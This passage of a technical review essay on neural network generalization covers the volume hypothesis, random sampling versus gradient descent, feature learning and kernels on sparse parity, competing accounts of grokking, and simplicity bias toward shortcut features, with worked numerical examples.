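With enough clean data, the choice between random sampling and gradient descent may stop mattering. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that under certain conditions a random exact fit has zero error on new data once the number of training examples reaches

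d − d₀ + 1

Here d is the number of weights, and d₀ is the dimension of the set of weights that compute the true function.

The proof counts dimensions. Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, which normally removes one dimension from the set of incorrect functions that still fit. Weights that compute the true function satisfy every equation, so the set of these weights never shrinks. Once the set of incorrect fits has fewer dimensions than the set of correct ones, a random fit is incorrect with probability zero, just as a random point on a surface has probability zero of being on a particular curve.

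In the earlier case of a student with hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a teacher with hidden layers of 10, the theorem guarantees zero error from 11,122 examples. Deep linear networks need at most one more example than the teacher has weights, however large the student is.

Above this threshold, gradient descent can do no better than random sampling. The volume dispute therefore concerns smaller datasets and tasks that violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires that the labels contain no noise, that the student can compute the teacher's function exactly, and that the network is a smooth (analytic) function of its weights, which excludes ReLU. For networks close to an exact fit, Yoshida and colleagues guarantee only that the error is small with high probability.

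Their experiments with Guess and Check on deep linear networks agreed with the threshold. For LeNet on MNIST, they used Adam instead, because Guess and Check would have taken too long. Another search method, which used no gradients, gave largely similar results. But the main MNIST experiment cannot show whether random sampling matches gradient descent, because it used gradient descent to produce the samples.

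### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the region around a single trained solution in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They define a network's local volume as the probability that random initial weights land in a surrounding region where the network behaves almost identically. They estimate it by moving away from the trained weights in random directions and measuring how far they can go before the behavior changes too much.

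In n dimensions, the volume depends on the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge, so rare long directions matter greatly. In a network with a million weights, a direction 1 percent longer than another contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A modest random sample will almost certainly miss the longest directions, so the estimate comes out far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using the squared-gradient averages that Adam already stores.

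They estimated the probability of randomly drawing a network that behaves nearly the same as Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about one in 10^(360,000,000). They do not know how far this is from the true value. The estimate also covers only networks that behave like this one, so it does not show how random networks with equally low training loss would generalize.

Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an added objective that made it perform badly on a separate set of images. The classifier still fitted the ordinary training data, but it generalized worse and had a smaller local volume than a normally trained network. This result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but the experiment compares only the kinds of solution that these two training procedures reach.

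Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training draws weights from the posterior. Gradient descent departs from the posterior even within a single basin. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another. With a flat prior and the loss as the negative log-likelihood, the posterior is ten times as wide along the flatter direction. Under gradient flow, the spread of the weights along a direction of curvature h shrinks as e^(−ht), so two spreads that start equal differ by a factor of about 10⁴³ at time 1. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume, even if training does not sample from the posterior within each basin.

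Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how the size of basins changes with the amount of data. A fully connected network trained on 60 MNIST images reached 67.5 percent test accuracy, while one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7 percent. Both networks fit the 60 images, but when Fan and colleagues measured the loss on only those images, the basin around the less accurate network was much larger. More data shrank both kinds of basin, but the large, poorly generalizing kind shrank faster. Gradient descent on a small dataset may therefore miss the better solution because its basin occupies so little volume.

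On image tasks, the size of the basins that training found followed a power law in dataset size. For the fully connected MNIST network, the largest distance to the edge of the basin shrank by about a third with every tenfold increase in data. On a spiral classification task and in modular arithmetic, however, training sometimes found basins smaller than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that the many small basins may have taken up more volume in total than the larger ones, but they did not count the basins to check this.

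Grokking illustrates the same ambiguity. In modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues found that the basin around the network kept shrinking while test accuracy rose. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), from Yang and colleagues' group, nevertheless finds an especially strong high-entropy advantage in networks that grok. Both findings could be correct if the solutions that generalize occupy many small basins with a large total volume. In that case, the size of the basin where training ends would be a misleading measure of the total volume.

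### A decisive experiment

A better test would use continuous weights and compare random sampling with well-tuned gradient descent in the same networks. It would vary the number of training examples, the network's width and its depth separately, and use well over 600 training images. On the smallest tasks, researchers could check the volume estimates against Guess and Check. On larger tasks, they could start the sampler from both trained and untrained networks and check whether it settles at the same test accuracy.

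If volume explains most of generalization, the error rates of the two methods should converge as the data grow, and further gradient descent from a typical random fit should bring little improvement. If gradient descent keeps a large advantage, especially in wide networks, the optimizer must be selecting unusually good solutions from those that fit the data.

The two methods could have equal error rates and still favor different functions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the share of initial weights from which training reaches a particular behavior. That share is the probability that gradient descent produces the behavior, and researchers could compare it with the probability that random weights fitting the same data produce it. Mingard and colleagues made a similar comparison using an infinite-width approximation for the random weights. Repeating it with direct estimates in networks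 of ordinary width would test whether gradient descent produces functions in proportion to their volume.

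## Does feature learning change what is learned, and does it help?

If gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume in parameter space, the features that form during training may have little to do with why networks generalize. Chris Mingard, who led the comparison of SGD with random sampling on MNIST, argued this in the discussion of an online post about that work, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*. On this view, learning features lets a network represent a function with fewer weights but does not improve its inductive bias. Much research on the rich regime is based on the opposite assumption, that networks outperform kernels because their features adapt to the data.

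### Freezing the inner layers

Mingard compares ordinary Guess and Check with a version that gives the inner layers random weights, freezes them and redraws only the last layer, ignoring any inner layers that make a fit impossible. Mingard argues that both versions produce the same distribution over functions. If so, and if training resembles random sampling, a network whose inner layers adapt has no advantage over one whose inner layers stay random.

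In an infinitely wide network with the standard scaling, redrawing all the weights until the network fits the data gives the same distribution over functions as drawing the inner layers once and redrawing only the last layer until it fits. This is because every random draw of the inner layers gives the same kernel, so a random last layer is equally likely to fit the data with any of them. Mingard extends the claim to finite networks, where it needs a qualification. Suppose a narrow network has two equally likely sets of inner weights, A and B. A random last layer fits the data one time in 10 with A, but one time in 1,000 with B. Redrawing all the weights gives A about 99 percent of the time, while redrawing only the last layer gives A half the time. Full sampling therefore favors inner layers that suit the labels, which is a form of feature learning and can change the distribution over functions.

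Mingard explains learned features in practical networks as compression. ResNet18 receives about 200,000 numbers for each ImageNet image, and its layers are at least a hundred times narrower than that. Random features in such narrow layers could not fit the data well, so the inner layers have to adapt, whereas a wide enough network would have all the random features it needs. Features learned on one set of images often help with another, which is an obvious objection to this account. Mingard accepts that features transfer but thinks random sampling could produce such features too.

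Mingard called the argument a conjecture and wanted SGD compared directly with random sampling at finite width. In a later thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard limits the match between the two to wide networks and links its breakdown to feature learning.

### Sparse parity with a fixed kernel

Sparse parity shows how much a network can gain by adapting its features. Suppose there are 50 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of four of them. There are 230,300 ways to choose the four inputs, and each gives a parity function that is uncorrelated with all the others.

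A kernel fit to n examples, Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), is a weighted sum of n functions that do not depend on the labels, so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The 230,300 parity functions are mutually orthogonal, so the shares of each that this space can capture add up to at most n. A kernel that treats all inputs alike captures the same expected share of each parity function, so that share is at most n/230,300.

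With 25,000 examples, the kernel can therefore explain, on average, at most 11 percent of the variation in the labels. Explaining 90 percent takes at least 207,000 examples. With 100 inputs instead of 50, the number of possible sets rises to 3.9 million, and the kernel needs 17 times as much data.

The task is much easier once a learner has found the four relevant inputs, because they have only 16 possible patterns, and a random sample includes all 16 after 54 examples on average. Finding the four inputs also takes little data in principle. Predictions from a wrong set match the labels only half the time, so 30 examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong set. Gradient-based training needs many more examples, because the gradients only weakly indicate which inputs matter. But recursive feature machines, which adapt their kernel, succeeded with 25,000.

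The limit also applies to infinitely wide networks with random weights, because their average prediction is a kernel fit of the same form. Freezing their inner layers makes no difference on sparse parity, but only because these networks do badly either way.

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London et al., 2025) compared trained networks with their NTKs at initialization. It used staircase functions, in which each product extends an earlier one, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and functions that depend on a few directions in the input. On both, the networks' errors fell orders of magnitude below the kernels' once the training set passed about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, however, a Wide ResNet and its NTK had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples. The benefit of learning features therefore depends heavily on the target function and the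 amount of data.

### The cost of matching the target by chance

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate how much data a network needs from how rarely a random network resembles the target. They measure resemblance by the alignment

A = ⟨f, y⟩ / ⟨y, y⟩

where ⟨f, y⟩ is the average product of the network's output and the target. An accurate network must have A close to 1, because the mean squared test error is at least (1 − A)² times the target's mean square. Random networks usually have A close to 0.

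The theory covers networks that train with weight decay and added noise until they reach equilibrium. Their weights are then random draws from a posterior, which gives more probability to weights with a lower training error. Each additional example can shift only a limited amount of probability toward well-aligned networks. If a random network has probability p of being well aligned, the number of examples P must satisfy roughly

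P ≥ (2κ/k) log(1/p)

where κ is the noise level and k is a random network's average squared error on the training set.

This agrees with the counting argument for sparse parity. Suppose the random outputs have variance 1 and the kernel treats all inputs alike. At most 1/230,300 of that variance lies along the correct parity function, so A has a standard deviation of at most 1/480. Reaching A = 1 by chance then means landing 480 standard deviations from the mean, so log(1/p) is about 115,000. With κ = 1 and k = 2, the network needs at least that many examples.

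The network is much more likely to match the target by adapting a few neurons. If each first-layer weight has variance 1/50, giving one neuron weights of 1/2 on the four relevant inputs adds only about 25 to log(1/p). The network has to do this for several neurons and also give them large outgoing weights. But the amount each neuron adds grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the number of possible four-input sets grows as n⁴.

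Rubin and colleagues generalize this comparison to deeper networks. In each layer, neurons can pass on the existing features unchanged, jointly amplify one feature, or individually specialize in particular features. The combination with the lowest total cost gives an estimate of the data required and predicts which layer will learn. The method reproduces known results for two-layer networks and makes new predictions for three-layer networks and attention heads. It predicts how the data requirements scale but not their exact values. The bound also becomes trivial as κ approaches zero, and Rubin and colleagues only conjecture that using a suitable effective κ fixes this.

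These networks learn features even though their weights are sampled from a posterior. At finite width, most random networks that match a difficult target have the right internal structure for it. The volume hypothesis is therefore compatible with features mattering, and may depend on feature learning to explain how a network can learn from little data.

### Rich training that does not help

Networks can also change their features substantially without generalizing any better. Göring and colleagues compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels. A convolutional network's NTK changed about as much in both cases on CIFAR-10. On staircase functions, true labels changed the NTK more once there were about 3,000 examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but hardly affected the network's error on new data.

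Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, designed a measure of richness that uses neither labels nor accuracy. In the richest possible case, a classifier with ten outputs keeps only the features in its last hidden layer that it needs to produce those outputs. The measure is 1 minus the centered kernel alignment between the actual features and this minimal set, so 0 is the richest value. They tested it by training a network on 1,000 MNIST digits and dividing the target outputs by different amounts, since smaller targets make training lazier:

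| Targets divided by | Measure (0 is richest) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 92.4% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 88.3% |

The new measure ranked the three runs correctly, but three older measures, including weight size and the change in features since initialization, did not.

Richer training helped in this experiment, but not in others by Nam and colleagues. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images scored below 0.1 whether none, a tenth or all of the labels were random. In another experiment, ten pixels of each MNIST image encoded the correct label during training and a random label during testing. A fully trained network relied on those pixels and generalized poorly, while one with only its last layer trained also used the rest of the image and generalized better.

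Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, lowered the measure from 0.66 to 0.07 for a VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and greatly improved its accuracy. Richness may not have caused the improvement, because batch normalization also changes training in other ways. The measure covers only the last hidden layer and assumes balanced classes.

### Over-alignment

Very strong feature learning can reduce accuracy even when the training and test images come from the same source. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) multiplied a network's output by c and divided its learning rate by c, so a smaller c meant stronger feature learning. They trained VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until each network classified more than 99 percent of its training images correctly.

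Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate c for every network. In one set of CIFAR-100 runs, the best accuracy was 53.57 percent with the default c = 1, even after tuning the learning rate, and 59.76 percent with c = 1/16. Reducing c further lowered accuracy. Training longer did not close the gap, because the networks had already passed their best test accuracy.

Choosing c well helped more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of ten kinds of dog, and varied how many of the generator's input dimensions could change. As this number rose from 32 to 128, the best c outperformed the others by a wider margin.

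To explain the optimum, Yeom and colleagues analyzed a two-layer ReLU network that learns to separate two noisy clusters of points. Smaller initial weights play the same role as a smaller c. Training has two phases:

1. The neurons first align with the training data, as in other networks with small initial weights. After a time that does not depend on the initial scale, every neuron responds to only one class or to no training example at all.
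2. The loss then falls noticeably. The set of examples that activate each neuron stays the same, so the network behaves approximately like a linear classifier that is increasing its margin.

Smaller initial weights lengthen the first phase, and the neurons align more strongly with directions that depend on the particular training sample. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. With larger initial weights, the network aligns less but overfits more. Their bound on the test error has a separate term for each effect, which implies that an intermediate initialization scale is best.

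The proof assumes that training examples from the same class point in similar directions and examples from different classes point in opposing ones. Photographs rarely satisfy this condition. The theory shows how an optimum can arise but cannot predict the best c for a ResNet.

### Grokking as a change from lazy to rich training

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalizes, so researchers can study what changes in between. They first reported it in 2022, in small transformers learning arithmetic. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits the data with its initial features and later learns better ones. They expect a delay when three conditions hold:

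- The leading patterns of the initial NTK match the labels poorly.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test losses fall together.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

The two-weight product model, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, can show this kind of delay. Suppose the true rule is y = 2.5x₂ and the only training example is again x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Start at a large scale, α = 10, and add weight decay of strength λ = 0.001. Under gradient flow, weight decay shrinks uᵢ² − vᵢ² as e^(−2λt), so at time t the model behaves as if it had started at scale αe^(−λt). It fits the example almost immediately, then drifts through the solutions that smaller initial scales would have given:

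| Time | Effective scale | Weights | Prediction on (1, 0), where the correct answer is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 1.000 |
| 2,303 | 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | 0.925 |
| 4,605 | 0.1 | (0.155, 2.423) | 0.155 |
| 6,908 | 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |

The output on the training example stays within 0.001 of 5 at all these times, while most of the improvement on the new input comes between times 2,303 and 4,605. Starting at α = 0.1 would have removed most of the delay. But if the true rule were y = x₁ + 2x₂, the model would start with the right answer and drift away from it. Researchers call this misgrokking, and Göring and colleagues cite it as further evidence that changing features need not improve generalization.

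*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes the same two stages more generally, in which training first converges rapidly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly toward the rich one. It also notes that without weight decay the transition tends to come later and be less sharp.

On this account, a network that starts in the rich regime should generalize without a long delay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) recommends making the initial weights smaller relative to the targets, for example by shrinking the weights or enlarging the targets. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, such changes removed the delay in several settings.

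The account also predicts that an independent measure of richness should change around the time of grokking. Nam and colleagues found this in a two-layer transformer learning modular division. Its features were lazy at step 200, before test accuracy rose, and rich by step 3,000, after the rise. Recursive feature machines show a similar delay on modular addition without gradient descent on network weights. This also suggests slow feature learning can be enough to cause the delay.

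### Grokking as slow relaxation

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares grokking to glass. When a liquid cools too quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and approach a more stable one only slowly. The paper suggests that training can likewise reduce the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a solution that memorizes the data. Solutions that generalize occupy much more volume, but the network approaches them slowly because gradients are tiny once the loss is low.

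The researchers tested this in a one-layer transformer trained on three formulas modulo 67. They estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. For x + y and x² + y, the volume did not shrink along the path from memorization to generalization, so the network did not have to pass through a rare intermediate state. For x³ + xy² + y, which the network never learned, the largest-volume solutions did not generalize either.

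On this reading, better exploration of weight space should shorten the delay, even if the weights stay large. The researchers built an optimizer, WanD, that adds noise and pushes the network away from loss levels it has often visited. On modular addition, WanD nearly eliminated the delay while the weight norm rose to about 175. Fixing the norm at 30 had largely removed grokking in a separate experiment, so a small norm can help but is not necessary. However, networks trained with WanD and with the standard optimizer AdamW both generalized after about 2,000 steps, so WanD shortened the delay mainly by making the network fit the training data later.

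In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of a transformer as it learned x² + y modulo 67. Early in training, the weights moved a distance of about 1 every 20 epochs. This distance fell to about 0.01 by epoch 100 and about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. They also started several copies from the same weights and added slightly different noise to each. Copies that split off later in training stayed more alike, a dependence on age that physicists also see in glass.

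They then disturbed the network whenever its path through weight space became nearly straight. Randomly swapping about 1 percent of the weights within each layer substantially shortened the delay, and adding large random noise had a similar effect. Swapping weights within a layer doesn't change the layer's norm, so it cannot help by immediately making the weights smaller. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear, although the norm commonly correlates with grokking.

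These results do not rule out the lazy-to-rich account, because noise and weight exchanges may also help the network learn new features. The two accounts differ on whether the features have to change, so researchers could test them by measuring richness while using WanD or exchanging weights. If a network generalized with nearly its original features, the lazy-to-rich account would be wrong for that case. The relaxation account would be wrong if networks reliably moved from memorization to generalization even where the generalizing solutions had less volume than the memorizing ones.

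*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the term "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms. It describes a linear network that cannot memorize its noisy training data. The network's training and test errors stay on separate plateaus until it escapes from a rank-one solution, and then both fall abruptly.

### Two-layer networks that match logical formulas

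Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied the prior, feature formation and generalization in a single model. Their network has two layers, and each weight can take only a limited set of values. Every setting of the weights corresponds to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is true when all the conditions in at least one of its groups hold.

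For example, the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND NOT x₁) copies x₂ when x₁ is 1 and copies x₃ when x₁ is 0. The matching network has one ReLU neuron for each group:

| Group | Weights on x₁, x₂, x₃ | Constant term | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 |
| x₃ AND NOT x₁ | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 if x₃ is 1 and x₁ is 0, otherwise 0 |

A weight of 1 requires an input to be 1, a weight of −1 requires it to be 0, and a weight of 0 means the input has no effect. The constant term is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1. The last layer outputs 1 if either neuron is active. The formula contains four inputs, counting repeats, one for each nonzero weight in the first layer. A function's complexity is the length of its shortest formula, which equals the smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights needed to compute it. The network can also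 reverse all its outputs, so a formula for the opposite function counts too.

Mingard's thesis describes the experiments in full. Among 100 million random networks with four inputs, constant functions were the most common and complex functions were generally rare. But parity functions were less common than other functions of the same complexity, so formula length alone does not determine how common a function is.

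The experiments trained a network with seven inputs on between 16 and 96 of the 128 possible input patterns. They mainly used a Monte Carlo rule rather than gradient descent. The rule proposes random changes to the weights, always accepts those that lower a combination of training error and weight decay, and sometimes accepts others. When the penalty for errors is large, it approximately samples from the weights that fit the training data.

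The prior correctly indicated which functions the network could learn. Without weight decay, the network eventually learned parities of up to four inputs but did no better than chance on parities of six or seven. On the seven-input parity, more training data lowered test accuracy. Changing any single input reverses this function's output, so a learner that gives similar patterns similar labels will be wrong more often as the training data includes more of a test pattern's neighbors.

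Weight decay biased the network toward shorter formulas, multiplying a function's probability by approximately e^(−λK), where K is the function's complexity. Weight decay also improved accuracy on parities of up to four inputs. On the four-input parity, the network reached 100 percent test accuracy, and its first layer contained exactly the eight groups in the shortest formula. Without weight decay, the first layer became sparse but not minimal.

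In this model, weight decay therefore improved the features and the inductive bias together, even though the network learned by random sampling. A greedy search that imitates SGD gave similar learning curves, but it does not use gradients either. The results cover only discrete weights and seven binary inputs, so they do not show that ordinary gradient descent would behave the same way.

A preference for short formulas also leaves some choices open. If x₁ and x₂ both equal the label in every training example, "copy x₁" and "copy x₂" are equally short, fit equally well and have the same prior probability.

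## Which feature is learned when several fit the labels?

Competing features usually differ in simplicity, strength and reliability, and each account predicts which one a trained network will use. The choice matters most when one is a shortcut feature, which predicts the training labels but fails when conditions change. For example, most photographs of water birds have water in the background. A network that relies on water will classify these photographs well but may mislabel a duck standing in a field.

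The accounts use different criteria:

| Account | Feature the network should use |
|---|---|
| Volume | The one whose rule fills most of the weight space that fits the training data |
| Norm | The one that fits the labels with the smallest weights |
| Alignment | The one that best matches the labels while the weights are still small |
| Order of learning | The one that lowers the loss fastest, with others added only while errors remain |

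A strong, simple feature often meets all four criteria. Many experiments therefore cannot distinguish the accounts. Making the shortcut fainter helps because the network learns it more slowly, though its rule is just as simple. Researchers can also make the shortcut fail on some training examples, so the network must learn another feature or memorize the exceptions. Changing the optimizer is the most direct test of the volume account because it leaves the weight space unchanged.

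### Networks that ignore a complex feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how one-sided the choice can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. In one dataset, a single input coordinate separated the two classes with one piece. Each of the other 49 coordinates also determined the label, but needed four pieces because its values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes.

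Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling a coordinate's values across the test examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones barely changed even the size of its outputs. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. Yet the networks learned the complex coordinates perfectly when the simple one was missing.

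Experiments on images gave a similar result. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck, and each half indicated the class. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it had to learn from the photographs alone.

Networks can learn a shortcut even when another feature is more reliable. In another experiment, the simple coordinate could predict only 95 percent of the labels, while each complex coordinate could predict all of them. Networks reached 98.4 to 99.9 percent accuracy on the training data but only about 95 percent on new data, and shuffling the simple coordinate again reduced their accuracy to chance. They had memorized most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a complex rule that fit every label. For the volume account to explain this, the shortcut plus the memorized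 exceptions would have to fill more of weight space than the exact rule, but Shah and colleagues did not measure those volumes.

Shah and colleagues studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on data in which one simple coordinate and one three-band coordinate each determine the label. One norm-based prediction is that training finds a network with a large margin, which would use both coordinates. They proved that gradient descent soon puts almost all the useful weight on the simple coordinate, even if it separates the classes by a much smaller distance. The maximum-margin theorems don't contradict this result, because they describe the limit of very long training, but they don't predict which feature the network uses after an ordinary amount of training.

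### Why the shortcut grows first

A three-point version of that dataset shows how early alignment favors the simple feature. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have label 1, and the point (−1, 0) has label −1 and appears as often as the other two together. Either coordinate alone determines the label, since the first equals the label and the second is zero only when the label is −1.

While the weights are small, a ReLU neuron's growth rate is proportional to the average of its output times the label. A neuron pointing along the first coordinate outputs 1 on both positive points and 0 on the negative one, so its average is 0.5. A neuron pointing along the second coordinate responds to only one positive point, and its average is 0.25. A neuron along the diagonal between them has an average of 0.35. Growth is exponential, so by the time a neuron along the first coordinate has grown 10,000-fold, a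 neuron held along the second would have grown only 100-fold.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved a general version for a smoothed ReLU and very small initial weights. The neurons that come to dominate all point in directions where this average is largest in magnitude. The data determine those directions, so a wider network does not find additional ones. For data with an XOR pattern, in which the label depends on two coordinates jointly, they also showed that the preference for few features grows stronger late in training, assuming that a four-neuron network converges as it did in their experiments. This suggests that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions, and their experiments on the digit-and-photograph images supported this.

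In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a shortcut and a more complex signal through training. Each input is a list of d values, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, so neither value predicts the label by itself. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a fraction λ of examples. The remaining values are noise. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network at once, using ordinary SGD on fresh batches.

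Training goes through three phases:

1. Very quickly, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its outgoing weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind.
3. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by the shortcut, those examples contribute little to the gradient. The shortcut's growth slows, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

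LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network still relies on the shortcut at the time when it would have learned XOR without the shortcut present. Its accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where the shortcut is right and 0 percent on examples where it is wrong. The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs grows, so examples where the shortcut is wrong become vanishingly rare. The analysis of the first two phases, in which the network learns the shortcut faster than XOR, also holds when λ is constant.

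With a constant λ, the exceptions eventually stop the shortcut's growth. Suppose λ is 0.1, so the shortcut is right on 90 percent of the examples and wrong on the other 10 percent, the exceptions. Under the logistic loss, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. Once the network is 90 percent confident in the shortcut, that probability is 0.1 for each example the shortcut gets right and 0.9 for each exception. The two groups then pull the shortcut weights in opposite directions with equal total strength (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), so their pulls cancel. Their pulls on the XOR weights add, because XOR is right on both groups.

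For an idealized single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated when XOR overtakes the shortcut. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001 and exceptions are reduced from 10 percent to 1 percent, XOR takes about 4.6 times as long to overtake the shortcut. They have not proved this for a whole network. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, XOR remained suppressed with 10 percent exceptions. When exceptions were common enough, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, and larger networks went on to classify both groups correctly.

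Even then, the networks kept the shortcut in one subnetwork, while neurons in another specialized in XOR. *Complexity Matters* (2024), an earlier study with parity functions, also found separate subnetworks and lasting shortcuts, and showed that easier shortcuts delay learning of the real signal more. Some methods for correcting a biased network retrain only its last layer, which can work only if the hidden layers have learned the real signal too.

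### How much data an exact rule needs

The dynamics explain how exceptions can weaken a shortcut over time. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead ask how many examples it takes for the better rule to be worth its complexity. They treat learning as a way to send the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects its predictions, so the total length is

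bits for the rule + N × (average bits per label)

where N is the number of training examples. The network should learn the rule with the shortest total.

In an invented example, a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90 percent of the time, while an exact rule takes 200 bits. Once the exact rule is described, the labels need no further bits. Correcting the shortcut's predictions takes log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for each correct one and log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for each wrong one, an average of about 0.47 bits per label.

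| Training examples | Total with the shortcut | Total with the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 bits | 200 bits |
| 405 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 479 bits | 200 bits |

The exact rule takes 190 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.47 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description after roughly 405 examples. If the shortcut were right 99 percent of the time, the exact rule would save only 0.08 bits per example and would need about 2,350 examples to become shorter. If the shortcut had no exceptions, it would remain shorter for any number of examples.

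More data can also make a network less robust. Suppose the robust rule is simple but imperfect, and a complicated set of clues about where each image came from predicts the training labels better. With enough examples, the clues' better fit outweighs their complexity, and the network should switch to them even though they will fail on images from other sources.

Marty and colleagues tested both kinds of switch with 32 × 32 images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below 5 and the rest. In one setup, the digit always determined the label, and its color predicted the label 75 percent of the time. In the other, the digit predicted the label only 85 percent of the time. Color alone did not help predict the label, but color combined with a watermark along the edge of the image always determined it. To use the watermark, the network had to memorize 100 random patterns.

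To estimate how hard a rule is to learn, researchers shuffled every feature except one and trained networks on larger and larger samples. They then added up the extra loss on new examples before the networks had fully learned the remaining feature. This total is low if a network learns the feature from few examples.

The networks switched from color to digits in the first setup and from digits to watermarks in the second, at close to the predicted training-set sizes. Across many versions with different noise levels and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switch was gradual, however, because a network can use parts of two features at once, which the theory does not allow.

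The experiment shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when both are present. It does not show that networks minimize description length in any absolute sense, because the description-length estimates come from training the same kind of network with the same optimizer and so already include the effects of gradient descent. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

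The account can also make sense of the 95 percent shortcut in Shah and colleagues' experiment. The noise affects an identifiable tenth of the examples, on which the shortcut predicts no better than chance, so encoding the labels with the shortcut takes only 0.1 bits per example on average. If a network needed 1,000 examples to learn a banded coordinate alone, at up to one bit per label, learning it could use up to 1,000 bits. Replacing the shortcut would save only 0.1 bits per example, so it could take as many as 10,000 examples to recover those bits. A training set can therefore be large enough to teach the complex feature alone but too small for that feature to displace the shortcut.

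### Parity features in two architectures

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports a broader test with more than 50,000 training runs. Each feature is a string of bits whose label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Longer strings make a feature harder to learn, and flipping some labels makes it less reliable. Paren compared fully connected networks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with small transformers.

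The first experiments used a single, perfectly reliable feature. With 8,000 examples, both architectures learned strings of up to 16 bits. Strings of that length have 65,536 possible values, so the networks had found the rule and not just memorized examples. With ten times as much data, the MLP learned strings of 22 bits.

The MLP needed far more data to learn the longer rule, though the rule is only slightly more complex when measured by its length under an ideal code. There are 12,870 ways to choose half of 16 input bits and 705,432 ways to choose half of 22, so specifying the hidden half takes about 14 bits for the shorter rule and 19 for the longer one. Predicting what a network will learn therefore requires a measure of difficulty for that network.

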